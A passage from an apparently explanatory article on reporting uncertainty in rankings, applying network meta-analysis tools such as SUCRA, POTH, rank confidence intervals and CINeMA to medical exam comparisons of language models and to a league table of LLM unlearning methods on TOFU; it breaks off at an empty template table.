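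The order also changed between medical fields. Google's Bard had a SUCRA of 44% for objective questions overall but came first in orthopaedics, with 72%. In one orthopaedic study, Bard answered all 120 questions correctly, while in a study of questions on weight-loss surgery, ChatGPT-4 was more accurate than Bard, by 83% to 76%. ChatGPT-4 came first in dentistry and Bing Chat in urology. The analysis assumed a common τ for all comparisons, but the article's text doesn't give its value, so readers can't tell how often the leading model would lead on a new set of questions.

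The review checked consistency by node-splitting, which compares the direct and indirect evidence for one pair at a time. Six pairs across the six tasks had a p-value below 0.05. We would expect a few such results by chance with so many pairs tested, but the p-value of 0.004 for Bing Chat against people is harder to attribute to chance. Two of the three conflicts on objective questions involved people. A likely reason is that the network treats all human test-takers as one competitor, although a medical student and a specialist would set very different standards.

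Model versions raise a similar problem. The reviewers excluded studies that didn't specify a version, but "ChatGPT-4" still covers whatever OpenAI was running under that name on the day of each study. They also ranked Bing Chat and Copilot separately, although these are names Microsoft used for its assistant at different times.

The evidence supports some broad differences but not most of the exact ranks. ChatGPT-4 ranked in the top three on five of the six tasks, which is more informative than a first-place rank on any single task.

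### Two evaluations each for the leaders

Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) used a narrower set of tests in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, pooling 120 evaluations of 16 models from 41 studies. They describe these as covering ten exam systems, but their table of studies lists fourteen.

| Model | Evaluations | Pooled accuracy | Lead over GPT-4 in the network | P-score | Lead after adjusting for exam |
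|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 2 | 95.4% | 12.8 (5.1 to 20.6) | 0.968 | 12.1 (4.5 to 19.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 92.0% | 10.7 (1.9 to 19.4) | 0.923 | 12.7 (5.2 to 20.3) |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 89.4% | 6.7 (3.6 to 9.8) | 0.837 | 9.1 (5.5 to 12.8) |

The leads are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 change places in the last column, where a regression adjusts for the difficulty of the exams. That isn't surprising given how wide the intervals are. If we treat the two network estimates as independent, GPT-o1 has about a 64% probability of being more accurate than DeepSeek-R1. GPT-o1's P-score of 0.968 is so high mainly because it almost certainly beats the older models at the bottom of the ranking.

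The pooled accuracies make the order look much more certain than it is. The interval for GPT-o1's pooled accuracy is 3.2 points wide, while the interval for its lead over GPT-4 is 15.5 points wide. The first interval is narrow because it comes from averaging GPT-o1's raw scores in two studies, without comparing GPT-o1 with anything else.

Kasagga and colleagues report very high heterogeneity, with an I² of 98.6%, which means that chance explains less than 2% of the observed variation in accuracy. Much of this variation comes from differences between good and bad models, but I² was still 88% after adjustment for model and exam. These figures describe variation in accuracy, not in one model's lead over another, so they can't replace a τ for the network.

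Measuring differences in percentage points also creates a ceiling. According to the regression, GPT-4 scored about 91% on the Peruvian exam, so no model could lead it there by 12.8 points. A lead of that size is possible on the Chinese exam, where GPT-4 scored about 75%. Differences in log odds would have avoided this problem.

Kasagga and colleagues describe no check for inconsistency, although their studies contain a suitable loop:

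- One study compared GPT-o1 with DeepSeek-R1 on the US exam.
- Another compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o on the Chinese exam.
- A third compared GPT-4o with GPT-o1 on the US exam.

The three comparisons come from different studies, so this loop could have tested the closest contest in the table, though with little power.

The large gaps are much more convincing. GPT-3.5 scored 22.6 points below GPT-4, with an interval from 20.4 to 24.8, and there were 21 direct comparisons of the two models. The network therefore distinguishes generations of models well, but it can't show which model ranks first.

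### A league table of unlearning methods

Unlearning methods are safety methods that try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without damaging the rest. Developers might want to remove private data, copyrighted books or instructions for making weapons. Retraining the model without the unwanted material would be the surest way, but it is too expensive for large models.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight cheaper methods on a benchmark called TOFU, which contains questions about 200 invented authors. They started with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, that had learned about all the authors, and tried to make it forget 10% of them. They could then compare each result with a reference model that had never seen those authors. Four of the eight methods show how different the approaches are:

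- GradDiff reverses ordinary training on the unwanted material, so that the model gets worse at it, while training normally on the rest.
- SimNPO also makes the unwanted answers less likely, but with a formula that weakens the push as the model forgets.
- RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material.
- IdkNLL trains the model to answer "I don't know".

In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) call reversed training "notoriously unstable at scale" and warn that it often damages unrelated abilities.

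Dorna and colleagues combined ten metrics into three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Memorization** measures how much the model has forgotten, so a higher score means less remaining knowledge. It combines four metrics, such as how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest.
- **Privacy** measures how closely the model resembles the reference model under four attacks that try to detect whether a text was in its training data.
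- **Utility** measures how much other knowledge the model keeps, and whether it still writes fluently when asked about the forgotten authors.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For SimNPO, this gives 3/(1/0.32 + 1/0.63 + 1/1.00) = 0.53. A single score near zero pulls the harmonic mean close to zero, however high the others are.

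### The same scores in a different order

The arithmetic mean of the three scores lets a strong score make up for a weak one. The next table shows both means, calculated from the same published scores, and the alternative ranking in the paper's appendix, which uses the harmonic mean of memorization and utility only. Ranks are in brackets.

| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean | Without privacy |
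|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.65 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (4) | 0.53 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.51 (7) | 0.40 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.55 (3) | 0.76 (2) |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.39 (8) | 0.14 (8) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.52 (5–6) | 0.69 (4) |
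| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7) | 0.52 (5–6) | 0.71 (3) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.59 (2) | 0.87 (1) |
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

GradDiff comes last, second or first, depending on the ranking rule. Leaving out privacy reverses the order of 19 of the 25 pairs of methods that the main table separates. Neither change comes from sampling error or new data.

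Unlearning is supposed to imitate the reference model, so the rules can be judged by where they rank it. Both means of all three scores place it above every method. Without the privacy score, its score should be 0.47, which would place it below six of the eight methods. The appendix lists 0.58, apparently copied from the main table.

The problem is the memorization score. A model that was never trained on information about the authors scores only 0.31, since it can still predict parts of an answer from the question and ordinary language. GradDiff's 0.97 therefore means that its model is now far less likely to produce the right answers than a model without that training, not that it forgot three times as well as SimNPO. This is also why its privacy score is so low.

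The arithmetic mean also has a weakness, because it lets perfect utility make up for forgetting nothing. The original model, left unchanged, would score 0.37, almost the same as IdkNLL, whereas it scores zero under the harmonic mean.

The main table is more sensible if the aim is to imitate a model that never saw the data. But a developer removing knowledge about dangerous viruses has little reason to care whether an attacker can tell that a virology paper was in the training data. Excessive forgetting may be acceptable in that case, and the appendix ranking could be more relevant, as long as the model keeps its other abilities.

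A third possibility is to set minimum standards before ranking the methods. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, includes a method in its leaderboard only if the model remains stable and keeps enough of its other abilities. Dorna and colleagues used a similar rule elsewhere in their paper, when they tested the reliability of their metrics. They excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility because they considered them unusable in practice. Applying that cut-off to the utility scores in the table would exclude RMU, UNDIAL and GradDiff, although GradDiff misses it by only 0.01.

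Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, propose a profile of six kinds of evidence instead of one overall score. The profile includes whether forgotten knowledge returns after later updates, which is missing from the league table.

Tuning also affected the order. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials, although the settings they list allow only 20 combinations for GradDiff and IdkNLL, and 24 for SimNPO. More importantly, they chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility, the same score as in the appendix. This was reasonable, since developers normally have no reference model for measuring privacy. But the rule favours settings that forget too much, which then counts against the methods in the main table. GradDiff might have ranked higher with gentler settings.

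The privacy score, which determines much of the ranking, relies on fragile measurements. Dorna and colleagues compressed the models or briefly retrained them on the forgotten material, then checked whether twelve metrics still gave stable results. The four attack-based metrics were the least robust.

### Why the table gives no rank probabilities

SimNPO leads RMU by 0.005 before rounding. Raising RMU's privacy score from 0.50 to 0.52 would reverse their order. The table has one result per method and no standard errors, so we can't tell how likely the scores are to vary enough to reverse the order if someone repeats the experiment.

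The published table doesn't give standard errors for the overall scores, and the probability that SimNPO is better than RMU depends heavily on them. If each score had an independent standard error of 0.002, that probability would be 96%. With a standard error of 0.05, it would be 53%. The table is compatible with both, so we can't calculate SUCRA or the probability of being best from it. Treating the ten metrics as ten repetitions wouldn't help, because they all describe the same trained model.

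The repetitions have to start early enough in the process. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, distinguish two sources of random variation. The training seed determines how the original model turned out, and the unlearning seed determines how the method happened to run on it. With *I* original models and *J* unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

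(σ²(training) + σ²(unlearning)/*J*) / *I*.

Adding unlearning runs on the same original model reduces only the variance from unlearning, not the variance from training, and most researchers use a single original model. In experiments with image classifiers, accuracy on the forgotten images after unlearning with a method called UNSIR, in percentage points, had a training variance of about 38.6 and an unlearning variance of about 22.9. Ten unlearning runs on one model would give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run on each of ten models would give 2.5 points.

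Image classifiers may behave differently from language models, but Lanyon and colleagues report that the problem also occurs with Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, the same model and benchmark that Dorna and colleagues used. Lanyon and colleagues trained a new starting model in about ten minutes, and Dorna and colleagues report that an experiment with the 1B model takes 15 minutes. At those speeds, the team could check whether SimNPO's lead is real by running all eight methods on ten new starting models, which would take about a day on one graphics processor if they kept the same settings.

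Many researchers still use a single seed. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses one training seed and states that it does not estimate the variation for competing methods because the published averages don't contain enough information.

When papers do report a spread, it can differ greatly between methods and between papers. On one biology measure in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), NPO scored 61.8 ± 16.7, SimNPO 61.1 ± 15.0 and RMU 37.5 ± 4.3. The 0.7-point gap between NPO and SimNPO is much smaller than either method's spread. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives SimNPO scores such as 7.244 ± 0.029 on TOFU. Reviewers therefore can't apply a typical standard error from one paper to another.

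### Could TOFU, MUSE and WMDP form one network?

A league table based on one benchmark can't show whether the order would hold on another. The obvious candidates for a wider analysis are the three benchmarks in OpenUnlearning:

| | TOFU | MUSE | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model should forget | Invented authors | News articles or books | Hazardous biological, chemical and computer-security knowledge |
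| How the model learned it | Researchers trained it on the material | Researchers trained it on the material | Ordinary training by the developer |
| Typical test | Longer answers to questions | Reproducing text and short answers | 3,668 multiple-choice questions |

Connecting these benchmarks is relatively easy because most papers test several of the same well-known methods. *Distinguishable Deletion*, for example, includes GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) goes further by running eleven methods on both TOFU and MUSE.

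However, changing the benchmark usually means changing the base model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* uses Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models on TOFU but Llama 2 on MUSE. *Distinguishable Deletion* uses Zephyr-7B for WMDP. If a method works on TOFU and fails on WMDP, these results can't show whether the benchmark or the model caused the difference. Separating the two would require running at least some methods on the same model across all three benchmarks.

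The benchmarks also measure different outcomes. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves TOFU's utility measure blank for MUSE-News because the measure isn't defined there. The privacy score requires a reference model that was never trained on the material, and nobody has one for WMDP, where the knowledge came from the original training data. "Forgotten" also means something different on WMDP, since a model with none of the tested knowledge would still get about a quarter of the four-option questions right by guessing.

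Reviewers could analyze forgetting and the loss of other abilities separately, measuring each as a change from the original model. For forgetting, they might use a log odds ratio for correct answers, as long as a good result means matching a model that never learned the material, not scoring below it. Reviewers would also have to decide whether NPO is one treatment or two, because researchers used different formulas for it on TOFU and MUSE before OpenUnlearning.

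With only three benchmarks, the 95% interval for τ would at best run from about half the estimate to six times it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) links existing methods to six benchmarks, including sets of harmful requests, but these differ even more in their assumptions and scoring.

### Do later comparisons agree?

Papers from 2026 give some reasons to doubt the ranking in the OpenUnlearning table and some to trust parts of it, but no paper discussed here repeats the whole comparison with new starting models.

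The strongest doubts concern tuning. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) identifies RMU as the clearest case of a method whose results depend on its settings, especially which layer of the model it changes. An automated search chose layer 4, while Dorna and colleagues tried only layers 6, 11 and 16 of their smaller model. Layers in different models aren't equivalent, but RMU was so close to first place that a slightly better setting could have put it there.

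*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) shows that such a choice can reverse a comparison. It tested RMU against a method called KL Min on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles both images and text. With a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to do nothing. With a rate of 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. Both comparisons were "fair" in that the two methods had identical settings. The paper suggests that the problem is worse for models that process images, so text-only results may be less fragile. OpenUnlearning tunes each method separately, which is an advantage here.

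GradDiff's last place looks better justified if the quality of the answers matters. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), GradDiff scored zero on all six measures of answer quality on WMDP's computer-security questions, including readability, on which the original model scored 5.53. Few developers would want to release a model that produces nonsense, even if it no longer reveals dangerous information.

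*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also provides some support for SimNPO. It adds a training objective to five existing methods and finds that SimNPO with this addition does best on both the news and book versions of MUSE. But this is a different benchmark, SimNPO was modified, and RMU wasn't one of the five methods, so the result doesn't settle whether SimNPO or RMU is better.

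*K-Bench* offers the most encouraging evidence that rankings of methods can be stable. The choice of method explained 64% of the variation in its overall score, and correlations between rankings on different base models ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. If this holds elsewhere, differences in base model between benchmarks would be a smaller obstacle to combining them in a network than they seem. But the rankings all come from one benchmark, and its published leaderboard uses a single seed, although the researchers ran three seeds for part of the comparison and got different scores.

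New methods also keep appearing. In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a method designed to make a model forget without disturbing what it should keep. The method came closest to full retraining in every image experiment, but they describe it only as "competitive" on TOFU and WMDP. To be added to the league table, it would have to be tested with the same tuning, metrics and starting models as the other eight methods.

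As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a network meta-analysis of AI safety methods. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of safety benchmarks, comes fairly close, but it examines how scores correlate with general capabilities across dozens of models. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews safety methods and sorts them into categories, but doesn't pool their effects. At least for unlearning, researchers have now tested the same few methods many times. The main obstacle is that they rarely publish the repeated runs and matching outcomes that a joint analysis would need.

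## How can the uncertainty of a ranking be reported?

A ranking based on repeated experiments can include a measure of its uncertainty, unlike the unlearning league table in the previous section. Several statistical tools measure different kinds of uncertainty, but none can detect a faulty test, so a league table also needs a judgement about the quality of the evidence.

### One number for the whole order

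Wigle, Béliveau and colleagues (2024), in *Precision of Treatment Hierarchy*, propose a single measure of how clearly the data separate the treatments, which they call POTH. If the data settle the order completely, the SUCRA values are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%. If the data give no reason to prefer any order, all the values are 50%. POTH is the variance of the SUCRA values divided by the largest variance possible for that number of treatments. With *T* treatments,

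POTH = *S*² × 12(*T* − 1)/(*T* + 1),

where *S*² is the average squared distance of the SUCRA values from 0.5. The result lies between 0 and 1, and P-scores can replace SUCRA values in the formula.

The four methods in the twenty draws from the second section had SUCRA values of 68%, 60%, 52% and 20%. These values give an *S*² of 0.033 and a POTH of 0.24. The rankograms give the same POTH, because POTH also equals 1 − 12*V*/(*T*² − 1), where *V* is the variance of a method's rank across draws, averaged over the methods.

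Wigle and colleagues calculated POTH for 267 published medical networks. The median was 0.67, and the middle half of the networks fell between 0.53 and 0.83. They also describe three examples:

| Network | Treatments | POTH | Networks with a higher POTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs to prevent fungal infection after a transplant | 5 | 0.33 | 95.5% |
| Drugs for persistent depression | 29 | 0.56 | 71.5% |
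| Side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 7 | 0.84 | 24.0% |

A POTH of 0.33 is no evidence for an order, because POTH averages 0.39 even when four methods are equally good and their estimates have independent, equally large errors. Chance alone spreads the estimates out. With five methods the average is 0.41. More data don't lower these averages, since the chance differences and the standard errors shrink together. Among the 267 networks, POTH reached 0.57 in some that had no statistically significant difference between any two treatments.

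POTH can be high even when the data don't show which method is best. Suppose methods A and B are certainly better than C and D, but the data can't separate A from B or C from D. The SUCRA values are then 83%, 83%, 17% and 17%, and POTH is 0.80. To show where the uncertainty lies, Wigle and colleagues suggest recalculating POTH for the top two treatments, then the top three, and so on. In the immunotherapy network, the recalculated POTH was lowest for the top three treatments, which had similar effects, although the order of all seven was fairly clear.

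POTH also describes average effects, so it can be high even when a method's effect varies a lot between studies. In the 267 networks, its correlation with heterogeneity was weak, between −0.07 and −0.14 depending on the effect measure. Wigle and colleagues point out that reviewers could calculate POTH from predictive P-scores instead. For the four ways to stop smoking from an earlier section, this lowers POTH from 0.73 to 0.32. The order of the treatments is therefore fairly certain for average effects, but much less certain for the next study.

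A ranking can be precise and still be wrong. Suppose one safety method ranks first only because the judge model counts gibberish as safe. If the researchers add enough questions, that method's first place will become certain and POTH will approach 1. POTH measures only how well the estimates separate the methods, and an error that affects every question in the same way separates them as clearly as a real difference would.

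### Which ranks could a method hold?

A rank confidence interval gives a range of ranks for each method. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, describe how to construct one from comparisons of every pair:

1. For each pair, calculate two one-sided p-values, one for each direction.
2. For each method, decide which competitors are reliably better and which are reliably worse, with a correction for the number of tests.
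3. The method's best possible rank is one plus the number of reliably better competitors. Its worst possible rank is the number of methods minus the number of reliably worse competitors.

The correction is needed because a method with many competitors will sometimes seem to beat one of them by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's procedure, which sorts the *K* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/*K*, the next with α/(*K* − 1), and so on, where α is the permitted error rate. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

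Suppose four safety methods have log odds ratios against the base model of −1.22 (A), −1.00 (B), −0.80 (C) and −0.10 (D), and the standard error of every difference is 0.20:

| Claim | Difference | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| A is better than C | 0.42 | 0.018 |
| B is better than C | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| A is better than D | 1.12 | below 0.00001 |
| B is better than D | 0.90 | below 0.00001 |
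| C is better than D | 0.70 | 0.0002 |

Each end of a 95% interval gets an error rate of 2.5%. Every method has three competitors, so Holm's three thresholds are 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.025. To find A's worst possible rank, we start with its smallest p-value, the one against D, which is below 0.0083. The next smallest, 0.018 against C, is above 0.0125, so the procedure stops. A is reliably better than only one competitor, D, so its worst possible rank is 4 − 1 = 3. No competitor is reliably better than A, so its best possible rank is 1.

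B and C also get intervals from 1 to 3. All three comparisons with D are statistically significant, so D's interval contains only rank 4. The data therefore show that D is the worst method, but not which of the other three is best.

Other measures make the ranking from the same data look much more certain. The P-scores are 95%, 66%, 39% and 0%, and POTH is 0.88, higher than in more than three-quarters of the medical networks. POTH rises whenever one order becomes more probable than another, while a rank interval shortens only when a difference passes a strict test. A's lead over C would have passed without the correction, because 0.018 is below 0.025.

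Each of these intervals has a 95% chance of being right if the method was chosen in advance. Readers of a league table usually look at the method that came first, and Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the guarantee doesn't cover a method selected after the ranking. A league table should therefore use simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of all being right. One way to get them is to apply Holm's procedure to all twelve one-sided tests at once. In this example the intervals stay the same, but with many methods they often become wider.

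A wide rank interval may mean that methods are equally good or that researchers haven't tested them enough, and the interval alone doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how large the differences between methods are, so Neuhof and Benjamini recommend printing the scores beside it.

The method also works for large rankings. Neuhof and Benjamini applied it to 45 AI models that users had compared in blind conversations. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained only rank 1. OpenAI's o3 ranked second, with an interval from 2 to 7.

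### Why bootstrap intervals are too short

The bootstrap is a more common way to get a range of ranks. Researchers draw questions at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and rank the methods on the drawn questions. They do this many times, and each method's range contains the middle 95% of its ranks.

Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when methods are equally good. Three methods tied for first place could each take any rank from 1 to 3, so Neuhof and Benjamini count an interval as correct only if it contains all three ranks. In their simulations with ties, bootstrap intervals were correct about 66% of the time, compared with about 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. Without ties, the figures were 98% and almost 100%.

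With 30 models, bootstrap intervals that should have been correct 95% of the time were correct about 57% of the time, whether each model had 10 scores or 200. One of the tied models always scores best by chance, and because the bootstrap draws from those same scores, it reproduces that model's lead in most of its samples.

The simulated draws behind SUCRA have the same weakness, because they centre on the estimated effects. A range of ranks taken directly from a rankogram is therefore likely to be too narrow when methods are nearly equal. The intervals from the pairwise tests avoid this problem, but they are often wider than necessary.

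### Predicting the rank on a new benchmark

A rank confidence interval describes the tasks that researchers have already tested. A rank prediction interval estimates where a method might rank on a task that nobody has tried yet. Neuhof and Benjamini construct one by first calculating a rank confidence interval for the method on each of *N* tasks. They sort the *N* best possible ranks and, separately, the *N* worst possible ranks, from the lowest number to the highest. If β is the permitted error rate for variation between tasks, the interval runs

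- from the best possible rank in position (*N* + 1)β/2, rounded down,
- to the worst possible rank in position (*N* + 1)(1 − β/2), rounded up.

If the new task and the old ones are independent draws from one distribution of tasks, the interval contains the method's true rank on the new task with probability at least 1 − α − β, where α is the error rate of the intervals on the individual tasks. This doesn't require a normal distribution or an estimate of τ.

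Neuhof and Benjamini tried this on TabArena, which compares 44 machine-learning models on 51 tabular datasets. Each model is retrained for every dataset, so TabArena resembles a comparison of safety methods more than most AI leaderboards do. With β = 0.5, the two positions are 13 and 39.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess, and places one version of the nearest-neighbour method above five other models. The prediction intervals instead show every version of that method near the bottom, with little variation between datasets.

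Two of the best models, RealMLP and CatBoost, had identical prediction intervals for different reasons. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most datasets. RealMLP's was precise on some and uncertain on others, and tended to be more precise when the task was to predict a number. A user with a specific kind of task would therefore learn more from the separate intervals than from the combined one.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the guarantee is only 45%. In simulations, the intervals were correct more often, at least 70% of the time in most set-ups, but readers used to 95% intervals could easily misunderstand them. A stronger guarantee needs more tasks, because the interval includes every rank if β is less than 2/(*N* + 1).

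| Benchmarks | Strongest guarantee with α = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 9 | 75% |
| 19 | 85% |
| 39 | 90% |

Few safety methods have been tested on even nine comparable benchmarks. In Africa and Mani's experiments, activation consistency training ranked both first and last of seven methods. If we treat their four kinds of misalignment as four tasks, its prediction interval runs from 1 to 7, and the formula guarantees only 55% coverage even for that interval. The guarantee is so low because the formula allows for any distribution of tasks and doesn't use the fact that every rank lies between 1 and 7. We can therefore conclude almost nothing from these four tasks about where the method would rank on a fifth.

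As with predictive P-scores, the assumption about the distribution is doubtful for safety benchmarks, because researchers don't pick benchmarks at random. Every method must also have been tested on every task. Where studies share only some methods, reviewers can use predictive P-scores instead, but these require stronger assumptions about how effects vary.

In the simulations, prediction intervals based on 60 tasks were about as wide as those based on 20. A wide interval may correctly describe a method whose rank depends on the task.

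### League tables that people check while results arrive

An ordinary confidence interval is valid if researchers decide in advance how many questions to ask and calculate the interval once. But many people watch leaderboards while testing continues, and may stop testing when the order looks clear. Each additional look increases the probability of seeing a false lead that arose by chance.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranks 200 times during a test of 2,000 questions. Ordinary 95% rank intervals led to at least one false claim in 30% or 51% of the runs, depending on the statistical test. With a single check at a planned time, the error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%. The problem was smaller when neighbouring models differed by 0.4 percentage points, but one of the two tests still led to a false claim in 11.7% of runs.

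An alternative method stays valid however often people check the results. In it, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each question that method A will score higher than method B. If the gambler always stakes a quarter of their money, it grows by 25% when only A answers safely, shrinks by 25% when only B does, and otherwise stays the same.

If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units during the test is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units at any point is therefore strong evidence that A is better. With this stake, that would take 14 wins without a loss. The actual method averages over five stakes, because the best stake depends on how large A's lead is.

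To rank several methods, Khosravi and Huo consider every possible order, including ties. There are 13 orders of three methods and 545,835 orders of eight. Each order implies that certain bets shouldn't make money. They rule out an order for good when the gamblers who placed those bets hold an average of 20 units or more. A method's rank confidence sequence contains the ranks it holds in the remaining orders. In the simulation of six equal models, this procedure led to a false claim in only 1.6% of runs.

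The same procedure can certify that a method is among the top three, and testing of that method can then stop. On results from 395 language models, it identified the top three models on MMLU using 6.2% of the full evaluation. Distinguishing the best models from one another took much more testing. Halfway through each evaluation, the procedure had certified half of the true differences among the 20 best models on MMLU and none on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions.

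Such a sequence would remove one of the incentives described earlier, because developers who stop testing as soon as their method leads would get a false certificate no more often than the stated error rate allows. The evaluator has to put the questions in random order, ask every method the same questions and fix the list of methods before starting. This last condition is awkward for a public leaderboard, where developers submit new methods all the time.

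The guarantee covers only the scores on the benchmark. Khosravi and Huo state that it doesn't extend to other tasks or to contamination, where the benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. It also doesn't cover differences between training runs, because it takes each trained model as fixed.

### Claims about part of the order

Decision-makers rarely need the complete order. In the twenty draws, the most frequent order (C, A, B, D) has a probability of only 25%, but A is among the best two and beats D in 80% of the draws. Papakonstantinou and colleagues calculate the probability of a claim like this by finding all the orders in which it is true and adding up their probabilities.

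Their main example compares death rates with three treatments for chronic lung disease and placebo. The treatments are salmeterol, fluticasone and a combination of the two:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| The order is combination, salmeterol, fluticasone, placebo | 28% |
| The combination and salmeterol are the best two | 53% |
| The combination beats fluticasone, which beats placebo | 62% |
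| Fluticasone is among the best two | 44% |

The first row lists the methods in order of estimated effect, as a conventional ranking would. That order is more likely to be wrong than right.

With many treatments, it is practically impossible to know the complete order. Papakonstantinou and colleagues sampled 500,000 possible orders for a network of 18 antidepressants, and only seven appeared more than once. Even so, there was a 92% probability that vortioxetine, bupropion and escitalopram were all at least as effective as fluoxetine, an older drug, and a 19% probability that they were the best three.

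Reviewers should choose their claims before they see the results, or they may pick whichever claim looks impressive. Daly and colleagues instead search for every claim with a probability above a threshold such as 95%. Nine treatments allow more than a million claims, so their algorithm has to avoid checking most of them. "A beats B, which beats C" can't be more probable than "A beats B", so if the shorter claim falls below the threshold, the algorithm skips every longer claim that contains it.

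They applied the search to five classes of blood-pressure drugs and placebo, ranked by how many patients developed diabetes. No complete order reached a probability of 95%. But there was a 97.7% probability that beta-blockers and diuretics held the last two places, and a 99.2% probability that angiotensin receptor blockers ranked above calcium channel blockers, which ranked above diuretics. These claims are more useful than a list of six SUCRA values, because readers can see which parts of the order have strong support.

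The search can also return ranks that aren't next to each other. In the twenty draws, C is either first or last with a probability of 85%, which is the most informative short description of its rank. An interval from 1 to 4 would not show that C is unlikely to be second or third.

Daly and colleagues don't correct for the number of claims they check. Their final list for the blood-pressure drugs has twelve claims, each with a probability above 95%, but the probability that all twelve are true could be as low as 78%. It is probably higher, because many of the claims overlap.

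These probabilities can also make a ranking look more certain than rank confidence intervals do. In the example with four safety methods, "A is better than C" has a probability of 98%, so the search would report it, but the rank confidence intervals don't separate A from C. A developer who planned from the start to choose between A and C can reasonably use the 98%. The rank confidence intervals are safer for someone who noticed the pair only after looking through the whole table.

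### Grading the evidence

Medical reviewers assess the quality of evidence with GRADE, a system that many health organisations use. Evidence from randomised trials starts out rated as high confidence. Reviewers can lower the rating to moderate, low or very low because of faults in the studies, inconsistent results, doubtful relevance, imprecision or signs that researchers left results unpublished. The rank statistics in this section are meant to measure only one of these problems, the imprecision of results from an existing set of tests.

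Salanti and colleagues argue that reviewers should grade their confidence in a ranking separately from their confidence in the effects, and they show why with the ear treatments mentioned earlier. The rankograms were reasonably precise, so they did not lower the rating for imprecision. But about 60% of the information came from comparisons with a moderate risk of bias, and another 15% came from one with a high risk. A test also found inconsistency between different parts of the network (p = 0.02). They therefore had low confidence in the ranking, even though it was clear.

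They also calculated how much each comparison contributed to the ranking. The comparison of antiseptics with no treatment contributed most, and only one trial had tested it. That trial was influential because it linked "no treatment" to the rest of the network. A single benchmark study could be as influential in a network of safety methods, so reviewers should be particularly careful when checking the studies that connect the network.

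CINeMA, a free web application, makes such assessments more systematic. Nikolakopoulou, Higgins and colleagues (2020), in *CINeMA*, describe six topics on which it records no concerns, some concerns or major concerns. Reviewers can then combine these into one of GRADE's four ratings for each pair of treatments. The topics translate readily to safety methods:

| Topic in CINeMA | Question for a safety method |
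|---|---|
| Bias within studies | Did the researchers tune every method equally and check the judge? |
| Reporting bias | Could unfavourable results be missing? |
| Indirectness | Do the benchmark and base model resemble the intended use? |
| Imprecision | Does the interval include effects that would change the decision? |
| Heterogeneity | Would the effect on a new benchmark change the decision? |
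| Incoherence | Do direct and indirect comparisons disagree? |

Reporting bias would be a concern for most safety methods. CINeMA's warning signs for this bias include a few positive early results and evidence mainly from companies with an interest in the treatment. New safety methods often have only one or two favourable papers, written by their inventors.

The ratings still depend on judgement. For one pair of heart tests that no trial had compared directly, 44% of the information came from studies with a low risk of bias, 32% from studies with a moderate risk and 24% from studies with a high risk. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* lists three rules for combining such figures. Reviewers can use the average risk, which is moderate here, the most common level, which is low, or the highest level, which is high. They should therefore choose the rule before they know which treatment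 it favours.

CINeMA rates confidence in individual comparisons, but Wigle and colleagues note that there is no equivalent formal guidance for rankings. Until there is, a league table can at least include the confidence ratings for the comparisons that determine its top places.

### A template for a league table

The template below continues the example of the four safety methods, with invented details. If a leaderboard has room for only one extra column, simultaneous rank confidence intervals are probably the best choice, because they show directly which ranks remain uncertain. The complete report should also state the smallest difference that would matter to a user.

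| Item | Example |
|---|---|
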